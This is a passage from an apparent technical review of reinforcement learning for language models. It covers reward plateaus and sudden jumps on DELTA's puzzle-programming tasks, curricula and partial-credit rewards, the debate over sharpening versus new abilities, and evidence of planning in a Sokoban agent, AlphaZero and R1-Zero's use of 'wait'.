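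Training may also stall because a model learns to give up. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers models that earn partial reward for choosing a safe fallback instead of attempting a task and failing. A model can learn to choose the fallback every time. The paper proves that the gradient then shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes, so training can hardly get the model to attempt the task again.

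### When a curriculum helps

A curriculum is a planned sequence of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. It can shorten a plateau, and in some cases learning depends on it. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that must choose a number close to a hidden target. In one version, the reward falls gradually with distance, so every attempt shows which way to move. In the other, the agent earns almost nothing unless it comes close to the target.

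With the gradual reward, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance, and a curriculum makes little difference. With the sparse reward and no other cost, the simplest form of the agent needs a time roughly proportional to

$$\frac{e^{D^2/2}}{D^2},$$

where $D$ is the starting distance measured in target widths. Moving the start from four widths away to six multiplies the learning time by about 9,000. With the gradual reward, the same move would add only about 11% if the agent has to come within a tenth of a width.

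With a penalty for effort, the agent can settle near zero effort, which Vastola and colleagues call quitting, and never reach the target. A good curriculum starts with a target wide enough, or exploration varied enough, that quitting is not a stable strategy, then narrows the target as the agent approaches. Narrowing it too early leaves the agent stuck at quitting, while keeping it wide for too long makes the signal needlessly weak.

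The model allows only one action per attempt and omits the critic that would normally help an agent learn from rare rewards. It explains why a curriculum can matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, but developers can't use it to decide how to schedule tasks for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

Easy tasks can be essential on multi-step problems too. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) gave a one-layer transformer two chains of points and a starting point on one of them. The model had to name the last point in that chain, and it could write down intermediate points first. It earned a reward only if its final answer was correct.

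They prove that if enough training examples start close to the end of the chain, the model learns to follow it one point at a time. It can then also follow chains from starting points much farther from the end than those it trained on. Without enough of these easy examples, its behaviour stays essentially unchanged even after exponentially long training.

The easy tasks can be hard problems made easier with guidance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, then gives the model limited guidance from a teacher on a few of them. With that guidance the model can occasionally succeed, which gives reinforcement learning successful attempts to reinforce.

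## Experiments on problems the starting model never solves

Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reinforce, so the hardest test of whether it can add a skill is to use problems that the starting model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built DELTA, a collection of programming problems, to run this test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. On one family of problems, their model went from solving none to solving nearly all after a long plateau.

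### A puzzle language the model had never seen

The family comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language with two kinds of working node. A puller removes a symbol from the front of the tape and sends the robot to a node that depends on the symbol's colour. A painter adds a symbol to the end of the tape. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the end node, and rejects one that reaches the reject node or loops forever.

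In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a certain pattern, such as BRRR (one blue symbol followed by three red ones).

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model in the main experiments, could not have learned these puzzles from its training text. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, and the researchers invented both the text syntax and the puzzles. But the general technique for HAS is familiar from computer science courses, where students learn to recognise a pattern with a finite-state machine that records how much of the pattern has appeared so far.

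The training set had 742 HAS puzzles and the test set had 100. Before training, the model attempted each test puzzle 128 times and solved none of them.

### Partial credit first, then pass or fail

Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, using 48 puzzles per training step and 16 attempts at each. The model made no progress with an outcome reward, which a program earned only by passing every test.

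They then tried a dense reward equal to the share of tests that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. A program can easily earn partial credit without solving the puzzle. For example, a factory that rejects every robot gives the correct result for every tape that lacks the pattern.

The two rewards worked when the researchers used them in sequence, training the model first with partial credit and then with the outcome reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test. That share then jumped to nearly 100%, and the trained model also solved the test puzzles.

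Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, showed the same plateau and jump on HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also showed them on REGEX, a problem family with more complicated patterns, but its performance collapsed when training continued long after the jump. The published settings list only one random seed, so the length of the plateau might be quite different in a repeat run.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but only in the looser sense, since their curves show success on the training puzzles themselves.

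### How many successes can a plateau hide?

A success rate "below 1%" covers very different situations. Each training step contained 768 attempts, which gives these expected numbers of successes:

| Success rate per attempt | Frequency of successes | Successes in 450 steps | Chance of 128 failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 8 per step | 3,456 | 28% |
| 0.1% | one every 1.3 steps | 346 | 88% |
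| 0.01% | one every 13 steps | 35 | 98.7% |
| 0.001% | one every 130 steps | 3 or 4 | 99.9% |

On an ordinary graph, all four rates look like zero. The last column also shows why 128 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give the highest success rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with $n$ failures and no successes:

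$$u_n = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 128 attempts, the limit is 2.3%. It falls to 0.037% for 8,192 attempts.

These limits apply to a single problem. The DELTA result is stronger because the model failed all 12,800 attempts across 100 test puzzles. Its average success rate was therefore probably below 0.023%, or about one in 4,300. At that rate, it would still have succeeded about once every six training steps. Training on the outcome reward alone failed, so probably either the true rate was much lower or the successes were too rare for the model to learn from.

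A single success can strongly affect an update. Under the usual GRPO formula, one success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about +3.9, while each failure has about −0.26. But at a success rate of 0.01%, the 35 successes expected during the plateau would cover fewer than 5% of the 742 training puzzles. The model must then have learned most of the family by transfer from a few solved puzzles. This is plausible because the same design solves every HAS puzzle, with only the pattern changed. Transfer would also explain why the average over hundreds of puzzles jumped. If individual puzzles had jumped at different times, the average would have risen gradually.

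The steepness of the jump gives some information about the growth before it. Suppose success rose from 0.01% to 1% over the 450 steps by doubling every 68 steps. At that pace, it would need about 380 more steps to reach 50%. If the growth rate were instead proportional to the square of the success rate, as in the two-action example of policy gradient, the climb from 1% to 50% would take about 5 steps. Steady growth from a tiny probability can therefore look like a sudden jump, even without a single moment of discovery.

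A lucky discovery late in the plateau could produce a similar curve. The training logs could help distinguish between the two explanations, since they would cover about 345,600 attempts from the plateau. If the number of complete successes per 50 steps rose steadily on a logarithmic axis, growth had been under way for a long time. A flat count followed by a sudden increase would be evidence of a late discovery.

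### What the model learned

Sun and colleagues publish the model's answers to the BRRR puzzle from before and after training. The untrained model already planned to build a finite-state machine out of pullers, but it left out the node types, so its program was invalid. Even with the node types added, the factory would have accepted only tapes that begin with BRRR, because it rejected the robot after any wrong colour. It also ignored yellow and green symbols.

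The trained model's program returns to the correct earlier state after a mismatch. It pairs each red-and-blue puller with a yellow-and-green one so it can handle all four colours. When the tape runs out, the robot circles forever, which counts as a rejection.

In this example, the model already had the general plan before training and learned to carry it out in an unfamiliar language, which required getting several details right at once. An outcome reward gives nothing for correcting just one of those details, while partial credit can reward a valid program that still gets some tapes wrong. This may be why the partial-credit phase was necessary, though one pair of answers can't show how the model usually failed.

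Whether this counts as a discovery depends partly on how discovery is defined. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible response some probability above zero. In that strict sense, training never makes an impossible answer possible. A more useful standard is whether the starting model succeeds often enough for training to find and reinforce those successes within its budget. By that standard, the HAS puzzles were out of reach with the outcome reward alone, and the partial-credit phase made them learnable.

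### What shortened or prevented the plateau

Sun and colleagues tried two ways to make the jump come sooner. One was experience replay, in which the training program saves successful answers and adds up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle comes up again. The jump came earlier, but success then rose more slowly than in ordinary training. The researchers suspect the slower rise occurred because an older version of the model had written the saved answers.

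The other method gave the model feedback during generation by showing it the tests its program had failed and letting it continue writing. Combined with replay, this also made the jump happen earlier, but it made training less stable. The model often kept its original wrong solution even after seeing why it failed.

A curriculum could replace the partial-credit phase, but only if its tasks were related to the target in the right way. The researchers first trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate ones, and finally on HAS. The intermediate families were about equally difficult for a set of four language models:

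| Intermediate family | Example puzzle | Result on HAS |
|---|---|---|
| REGEX | Accept tapes made of one or more copies of RBR, with an optional B at the end | Nearly complete success |
| COMPR | Read blue as 1 and red as 0, and accept binary numbers of at least 13 | Success stayed low |

REGEX and HAS both require the model to recognise patterns, while COMPR requires it to compare numbers. Huang and colleagues cite the DELTA jump as an example of what their theory explains. But in their theory, a task's difficulty depends only on its length, so it can't predict which of these two curricula will work.

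Partial credit did not help with every family. In PREPEND, the factory has to put symbols such as BR at the beginning of the tape, but painters can only add to the end. One solution is to paint a yellow marker followed by BR, move every original symbol from the front to the back, and then remove the marker. Partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test during training. A plateau can therefore look much the same whether or not a jump will follow.

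The amount of supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning can also affect whether reward rises. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) reports an experiment that started reinforcement learning from different points in a supervised training run. When it started after 21% of the supervised steps, reward stayed at zero throughout for all three versions of the model. When it started after 43%, reward began to rise for two versions but stayed at zero for the third, whose input recorded past actions but not the resulting states.

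*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model. With an outcome reward, the number of graded attempts that training needs depends on how likely the starting model is to answer correctly. With a reward for each step, the number grows only in proportion to the length of the answer. DELTA's partial credit falls between these because it gives more detail than pass or fail but is still based only on the finished program.

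### A jump without a partial-credit phase

Sun and colleagues saw another jump on problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. The model had to write a program that calculates where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. The problems came in six families, with features such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls, and each family had 1,000 basic training problems.

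With only the outcome reward, success stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to about 70%. By then, the model had seen each problem less than twice on average, so it can't have been memorising answers. All six families require code that handles collisions correctly. The researchers think the model learned to write such code reliably at that point, which would explain why success rose on so many problems at once.

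They then tested the model on new problems:

| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| New basic problems | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Basic problems that combine two trained features | 60–70% |
| Special cases in which the ball repeats its path exactly | near 0% |

The untrained model had solved almost none of the combined problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining features was relatively easy because a programmer can join separate pieces of simulation code. The repeating paths required the model to find a mathematical regularity, which training had not taught it to do.

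The model's success at simulating bouncing balls rose abruptly during training, but it still depended heavily on the difficulty of the problem and varied gradually with it. An evaluator who saw only the training curve might miss the dependence on difficulty and conclude that the model had suddenly learned the skill.

### New abilities or sharper ones?

DELTA is part of a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they could already do. The best-known defence of the second view, often called sharpening, is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

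The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when given dozens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models matched and usually surpassed them. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter starting model than for its trained version.

The starting model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. They conclude that current reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, while learning from a stronger model's answers can widen it.

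Supporters of the opposite view often cite ProRL, an unusually long training run by Nvidia researchers. They reported that it taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems that had defeated the starting model. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four tasks show how varied the results were:

| Task | Attempts in the large test | Starting model, 1 attempt | Starting model, large test | ProRL, 1 attempt | ProRL, large test |
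|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice problems | 8,192 | 0% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 4,096 | 0% | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 16,384 | 2% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 4% | 40% | 28% | 30% |

The starting model could solve most of the dice and graph-colouring problems occasionally, although the results look like new abilities if each model has only one attempt. On BoxNet, ProRL kept its lead in the large test. On leg counting, it failed on some problems that the starting model could solve. Across all the benchmarks, the later version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model never did, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance affects which very rare successes turn up, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

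DELTA provides stronger evidence for a new ability than the dice result does. Its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the HAS puzzles with 128 attempts, whereas the starting model in Wu and colleagues' study solved 32% of the dice problems and 25% of the graph-colouring ones with the same number. However, 128 attempts is a small number by Wu and colleagues' standards.

The two sides also used different problems and rewards. Yue and colleagues used outcome rewards and common benchmarks on which the starting models had some success. Sun and colleagues chose problems with no observed successes and began by giving partial credit. Sun and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills when the problems are easier or the training method is weaker.

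### Evidence from 2026

More recent experiments make the distinction between adding skills and sharpening existing ones look less clear. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, trained models on single calculations in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five calculations. They looked at the test tasks that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, the success rate was at least 12.5% on 22.6% of these tasks, and it averaged about 60% on the tasks that reached this threshold.

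They explain this by the way reliability compounds across steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes the whole task on 0.24% of attempts and has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Raising the reliability of each step to 70% raises success on the whole task to 17%. Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, although training only sharpened the individual steps. Sharpening can therefore produce an onset that looks abrupt, so resolving whether training creates new capabilities or sharpens existing ones would not show whether skills appear suddenly.

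Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that account for a trained model's advantage. The starting model answered 120 competition mathematics problems, but wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, the researchers substituted the trained model's token. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised success from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough for about a third of the gain.

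Sharpening the starting model's preferences generally, without help from the trained model, did not reproduce the gain on these problems. Training had changed only a few particular decisions, and the starting model could continue successfully once the trained model made those decisions for it. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of problems, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, so the combination kept some of the variety that training had removed.

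In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning on the range of problems a model can solve depends on the task, the model and the training data. Training on mathematics usually reduced the share of problems that a model could solve in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, however, the share rose from 34% to 51% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

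They also compared the strategies this model used before and after training. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that did not appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers is a small sample, since a strategy the starting model used 5% of the time would be missing from it 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can widen a model's range just by making rare strategies more common.

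Outside help seems to be a more reliable way to expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ordinary training lowered the share of problems that models solved in 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. When a stronger model also supplied worked solutions to 20 problems in each of three rounds, the share rose by 9.8 points over the starting models.

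These results suggest that outcome rewards mainly make rare successes common, and that they can do this even from very low starting success rates. When the starting rate is too low, training needs another source of information, such as partial credit, related tasks or a teacher. DELTA had such a source, so it does not show that an outcome reward alone can create a skill.

### From writing programs to acting

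Writing a DELTA answer resembles a long agent task in some ways. The model makes many choices that depend on earlier ones in a response of up to about 10,000 tokens, and a single error can make the whole program fail. The model also has to keep track of what each part of the program does.

But in DELTA the model gets no new information while it works. An agent sees the result of each command, so it may recover from mistakes that would ruin a DELTA program. This could make early successes more common and plateaus shorter, and multi-turn training has already raised pass@8 when agents had enough turns. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that interaction over many turns might take models beyond sharpening. The closest DELTA came to this was the single round of test feedback, which made the jump happen earlier, though the model often failed to correct its mistakes.

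The training data also differed from the more varied mixture of tasks that developers usually use to train agents. Every HAS puzzle had essentially the same solution, and the model attempted each one about 470 times during the plateau. If HAS puzzles had made up 1% of a larger mixture, the same amount of practice would have taken 45,000 steps instead of 450, and a jump on those puzzles would have raised the average score by only one point. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers track the hardest problems separately.

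## How planning appears during training

A jump in success, like the one on DELTA's puzzles, doesn't show that a model has started to plan. Researchers have looked for planning more directly, in the text that models write, in their internal activations and in their behaviour. Their results are easy to confuse without separate names for what they found:

- A planning phrase is wording that announces a strategic move, such as "let's try a different approach".
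- A planning representation is information in a network's activations about what the agent will do later.
- A causal plan is a planning representation that steers the agent, so that editing the representation changes what the agent does.

A model can write a planning phrase without following it, and a network can hold information it never uses. The best evidence for plans that affect an agent's actions comes from agents that learned a game from scratch, while the evidence on planning phrases comes from language models trained on mathematics and logic puzzles.

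### A box-pushing agent that plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained for 250 million moves on 8-by-8 grids with four boxes. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting how the game would respond to its moves. Its network had a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updated this memory three times before every move.

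Bush and colleagues guessed that such an agent would plan square by square. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take weighted sums of activations, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers in the agent's memory for that square and had only 160 weights, so it could do little reasoning of its own. Probes given the board instead of the agent's memory did far worse. The memory therefore held information about the agent's future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the board.

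To find out whether the agent used this information, the researchers edited it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent chose the short option. Each edit was an addition,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

where $g$ is the memory for one square and $w_k$ is the probe's set of weights for the answer $k$. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random probes:

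| Success rate of edits | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The contrast is clearest in the third layer. In the first layer, edits to the box's route worked only about 25 percentage points more often than random edits.

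Bush and colleagues could also watch plans form by reading the memory after every update. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they met. This resembles bidirectional search. In some levels, the first route would have got a box stuck in a corridor, and a longer route replaced it a few updates later. Such cases are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans as well as forming them, but they are less convincing than the edits because the researchers selected them as illustrations.

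A more systematic test used levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. If the agent searches backward from that box, it should need more time when the corridor is longer. The researchers held the agent still for a few "thinking steps" before its first move. Each step allowed three more memory updates. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half the levels with corridors of length 2, two steps for length 10 and three for length 14.

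*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) partially checks these findings. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban player and the research question, but not the results. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of the 11 main findings. They were better at finding the representations than at showing what the representations did, and they missed the bidirectional search. Chung worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

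### When the Sokoban plans arrived

The jumps with network depth in simulated robots came from comparing separate networks, but Bush and colleagues followed one agent through training. They saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million, a fifth of the full run, and trained new probes for each one. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each checkpoint solved with five thinking steps than without them.

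Checkpoints whose memory predicted their future moves more accurately also gained more from thinking steps, and this held in all three layers. The same checkpoints improved their plans more during the extra updates.

Bush and colleagues say that both the representations and the ability to refine plans emerge early in training. After 50 million moves, the probes were still somewhat less accurate than on the finished agent, so the representations kept improving slowly. The researchers did not calculate how long the main rise took.

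A representation that starts forming almost as soon as training begins has no long plateau before it, however quickly it forms, so an early onset is not necessarily abrupt.

The correlation between the two measures also doesn't show whether they rose gradually or abruptly, because a strong correlation is compatible with two gradual rises, two jumps, or one of each. Two quantities that both rise in a straight line over 50 checkpoints are perfectly correlated. If one of them instead jumps from its lowest to its highest value halfway through, the correlation is still about 0.87.

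Part of the rise in probe accuracy may also have little to do with planning. The probes predict the agent's own future moves, and an agent that moves almost at random early in training is hard to predict from any information. As its behaviour becomes more consistent, the probes' accuracy should rise even if the agent doesn't get better at planning.

Bush and colleagues showed that the agent's internal plan affects its actions by editing the plan's representation, but they did this only on the finished agent. Repeating the edits at every checkpoint would show when the representation began to affect the agent's actions, and whether it did so suddenly. For now, the closest substitute is the performance gain from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they consider it an open question whether a generic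 agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learns board games by playing against itself. Its designers built in a search procedure that looks ahead during play. Studies of its training can therefore show when its network learned concepts useful for planning, but not when it learned to plan.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) trained probes for human chess concepts at every layer of the network and at many points in training. The probes reliably reconstructed many of the concepts, though often incompletely. This method can show when information about a concept becomes available in the network, but not when the program begins to use it.

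*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) adds tests of whether AlphaZero uses concepts when it plays Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board made of hexagonal cells. One important concept is the bridge, a pair of a player's pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and completes the connection. The researchers used probes to look for such concepts in the network, and set up positions in which AlphaZero had to use a concept to win.

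AlphaZero improved on these positions about halfway through training. In another case of hidden progress, information related to the bridge built up earlier, but AlphaZero could act on it only from about 60% of the way through.

The bridge appears late in training, which makes it a better candidate for abrupt learning than the Sokoban plans. But its late start doesn't show that it was learned abruptly, because it could have developed slowly or quickly over the remaining 40% of training. AlphaZero also never learned to use some concepts fully. At the end of training, it still played moves that could not affect the game in 25% of the tests designed to detect such moves.

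### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

The best-known claim of a sudden change in how a language model reasons is about R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO for 10,400 steps without first showing it worked examples. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the required format. Accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

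DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during this run, a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" when it reconsidered its work. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "check", "verify" and "mistake". Their combined frequency grew gradually over the run, increasing five- to sevenfold.

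The spike also came at about the time that DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, at step 8,200. DeepSeek reports that this change made accuracy and response length jump. A response cut off before its answer can't earn the reward for a correct one, so a higher limit can raise accuracy at once. DeepSeek does not link the new limit to the spike in "wait", but longer responses give the model more room to reconsider its work. The run is therefore weak evidence that such a jump would happen under constant settings.

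DeepSeek's own example shows that the wording may reveal little. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides, as it did at the start of its first attempt. The published extract ends before the second attempt differs from the first.

### Was the behaviour new?

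In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero. They found that the base model already reflected on its own work fairly often. In one answer, it broke off to write "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

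Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for the growing length of responses, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. The usual version of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens receives an eighth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore tends to favour long wrong answers over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers became much shorter.

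Other runs show no sudden change. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They tracked words such as "check", "verify" and "yet" over the first 1,800 training steps, and all became more common without a jump. Average response length grew almost linearly, from 500 to 2,000 tokens in 1,000 steps. The model was already reflecting on its work and exploring alternatives by step 10.

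This model had been trained to follow instructions, so it may have learned these habits before reinforcement learning began. However, when Xie and colleagues started from the version without that training, reward, accuracy and response length followed nearly the same curves.

Xie and colleagues also found that responses containing "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards than those without it, while responses containing "recheck" earned lower ones, even though the words have similar meanings. They suggest that the model wrote "recheck" when it was unsure of its answer. A rise in the combined count of such words therefore doesn't show whether the model has become better at correcting itself.

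### Where "wait" comes from

In October 2026, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They counted a model as using the word if it wrote it at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens:

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
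| Fine-tuning such a model on written-out reasoning | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row improved by a median of 42.9 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark, so large gains don't depend on the word. The one exception was based on Qwen3-4B, and Kou and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model had already learned the word, though its outputs didn't show this.

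The word was nearly absent during the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage. Its rate rose to about 4 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, a later stage whose data included examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, before it fell back to 12.4.

Another recipe had the opposite effect. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait", after which the model used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. They then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word no longer appeared in a sample of about 3 million tokens.

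R1-Zero fits this pattern, because Liu and colleagues found that its starting model already wrote "wait". But the largest models in these reinforcement learning experiments had 32 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion, so the pattern may not hold at that scale. The rates also depend heavily on how researchers sample the text. With less random sampling, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens instead of about 12.

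The way the model wrote the word "wait" did change fairly abruptly. During OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, the share of uses written as "Wait" followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. Kou and colleagues describe this as a change of level between steps 1,000 and 1,900 rather than a gradual trend. A sudden change in punctuation doesn't necessarily reflect a new reasoning ability.

### From procedures to strategy

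Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that a model first learns to carry out procedures such as arithmetic reliably, and that further gains then come mainly from exploring strategies. This order is plausible because a single calculation error can ruin a solution even when its strategy is good.

To measure strategy, they collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and used software to group those with similar meanings. They kept the fifth of the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Phrases in these groups, such as "let's consider the case", counted as planning, and all other text counted as execution. They then tracked two main quantities during training:

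1. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a piece of text. On execution text, it fell sharply at first and then levelled off, so the model quickly became more confident about routine steps.
2. Semantic entropy measures how varied the planning phrases are. It is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of phrase $i$ among all the planning phrases. Four equally common phrases give a value of 2, and eight give 3. It rose steadily in the Qwen models, and in a Llama model it began to rise later in training. Accuracy and response length rose with it.

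This is evidence of a gradual shift. Wang and colleagues describe the two phases as overlapping and found that the first could be short or absent in stronger models.

It is also less certain that the shift concerns planning. The procedure selects phrases because they are common across solutions, without checking that they direct the reasoning. Randomly removing 30% of the phrases left the curves looking much the same, so the result doesn't depend on a few of them. That doesn't show that the phrases measure strategy, since a model could vary its phrasing more while solving problems in the same way.

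Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the causes of failed attempts. Planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors during training, and in one Qwen model the other errors did not fall. However, the number of planning errors could have fallen more because they were more common to begin with. Model judges can also get the direction of a trend wrong. When Kou and colleagues checked 60 sentences by hand, the share that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during OLMo-3's training. One model judge's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

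### Do planning phrases change what a model does?

These experiments have shown sudden changes only in the wording of language models. No one has yet shown that a planning representation or a causal plan appears suddenly. The implications of a sudden change in wording for planning therefore depend on whether the phrases affect the solution.

Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen planning phrases directly by changing GRPO so that a token in such a phrase received the advantage $A + 0.2|A|$ instead of $A$. An advantage of +1 becomes +1.2 and one of −1 becomes −0.8, so planning phrases are rewarded more in successful attempts and penalised less in failed ones. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.0% on the 2024 AIME with this rule and 24.9% with ordinary GRPO. A Llama model did better with the rule on four of six benchmarks and worse on the other two.

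These gains suggest that some of the phrases help, as does the earlier finding by Zhang, Lu and colleagues that a model gained about a third of the benefit of training just by beginning its answers with "Alright". But an opening word may help without expressing a plan, by leading the model into a style of text in which correct solutions are more common.

Kou and colleagues tested more directly whether "wait" responds to the state of the work. They gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences:

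| | After an error | After correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The word "wait" gave some indication of an error both before and after training. It also became more common after correct work, so many of its uses are false alarms. If one step in twenty contained an error and these rates applied to every step, only about 13% of the trained model's uses of "wait" would follow a mistake.

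This experiment shows that an error can prompt the phrase, but not that the phrase leads the model to correct the error. In Sokoban, by contrast, researchers changed the agent's route by editing a representation. A comparable test for a reasoning model would involve finding a representation of its intended next steps, editing it at successive checkpoints, and recording when the edits began to change the solution. As in DELTA, the models here got no new information while they worked, whereas an agent revising its plans during a long task needs an accurate record of what has changed.

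## Keeping track of state over many steps

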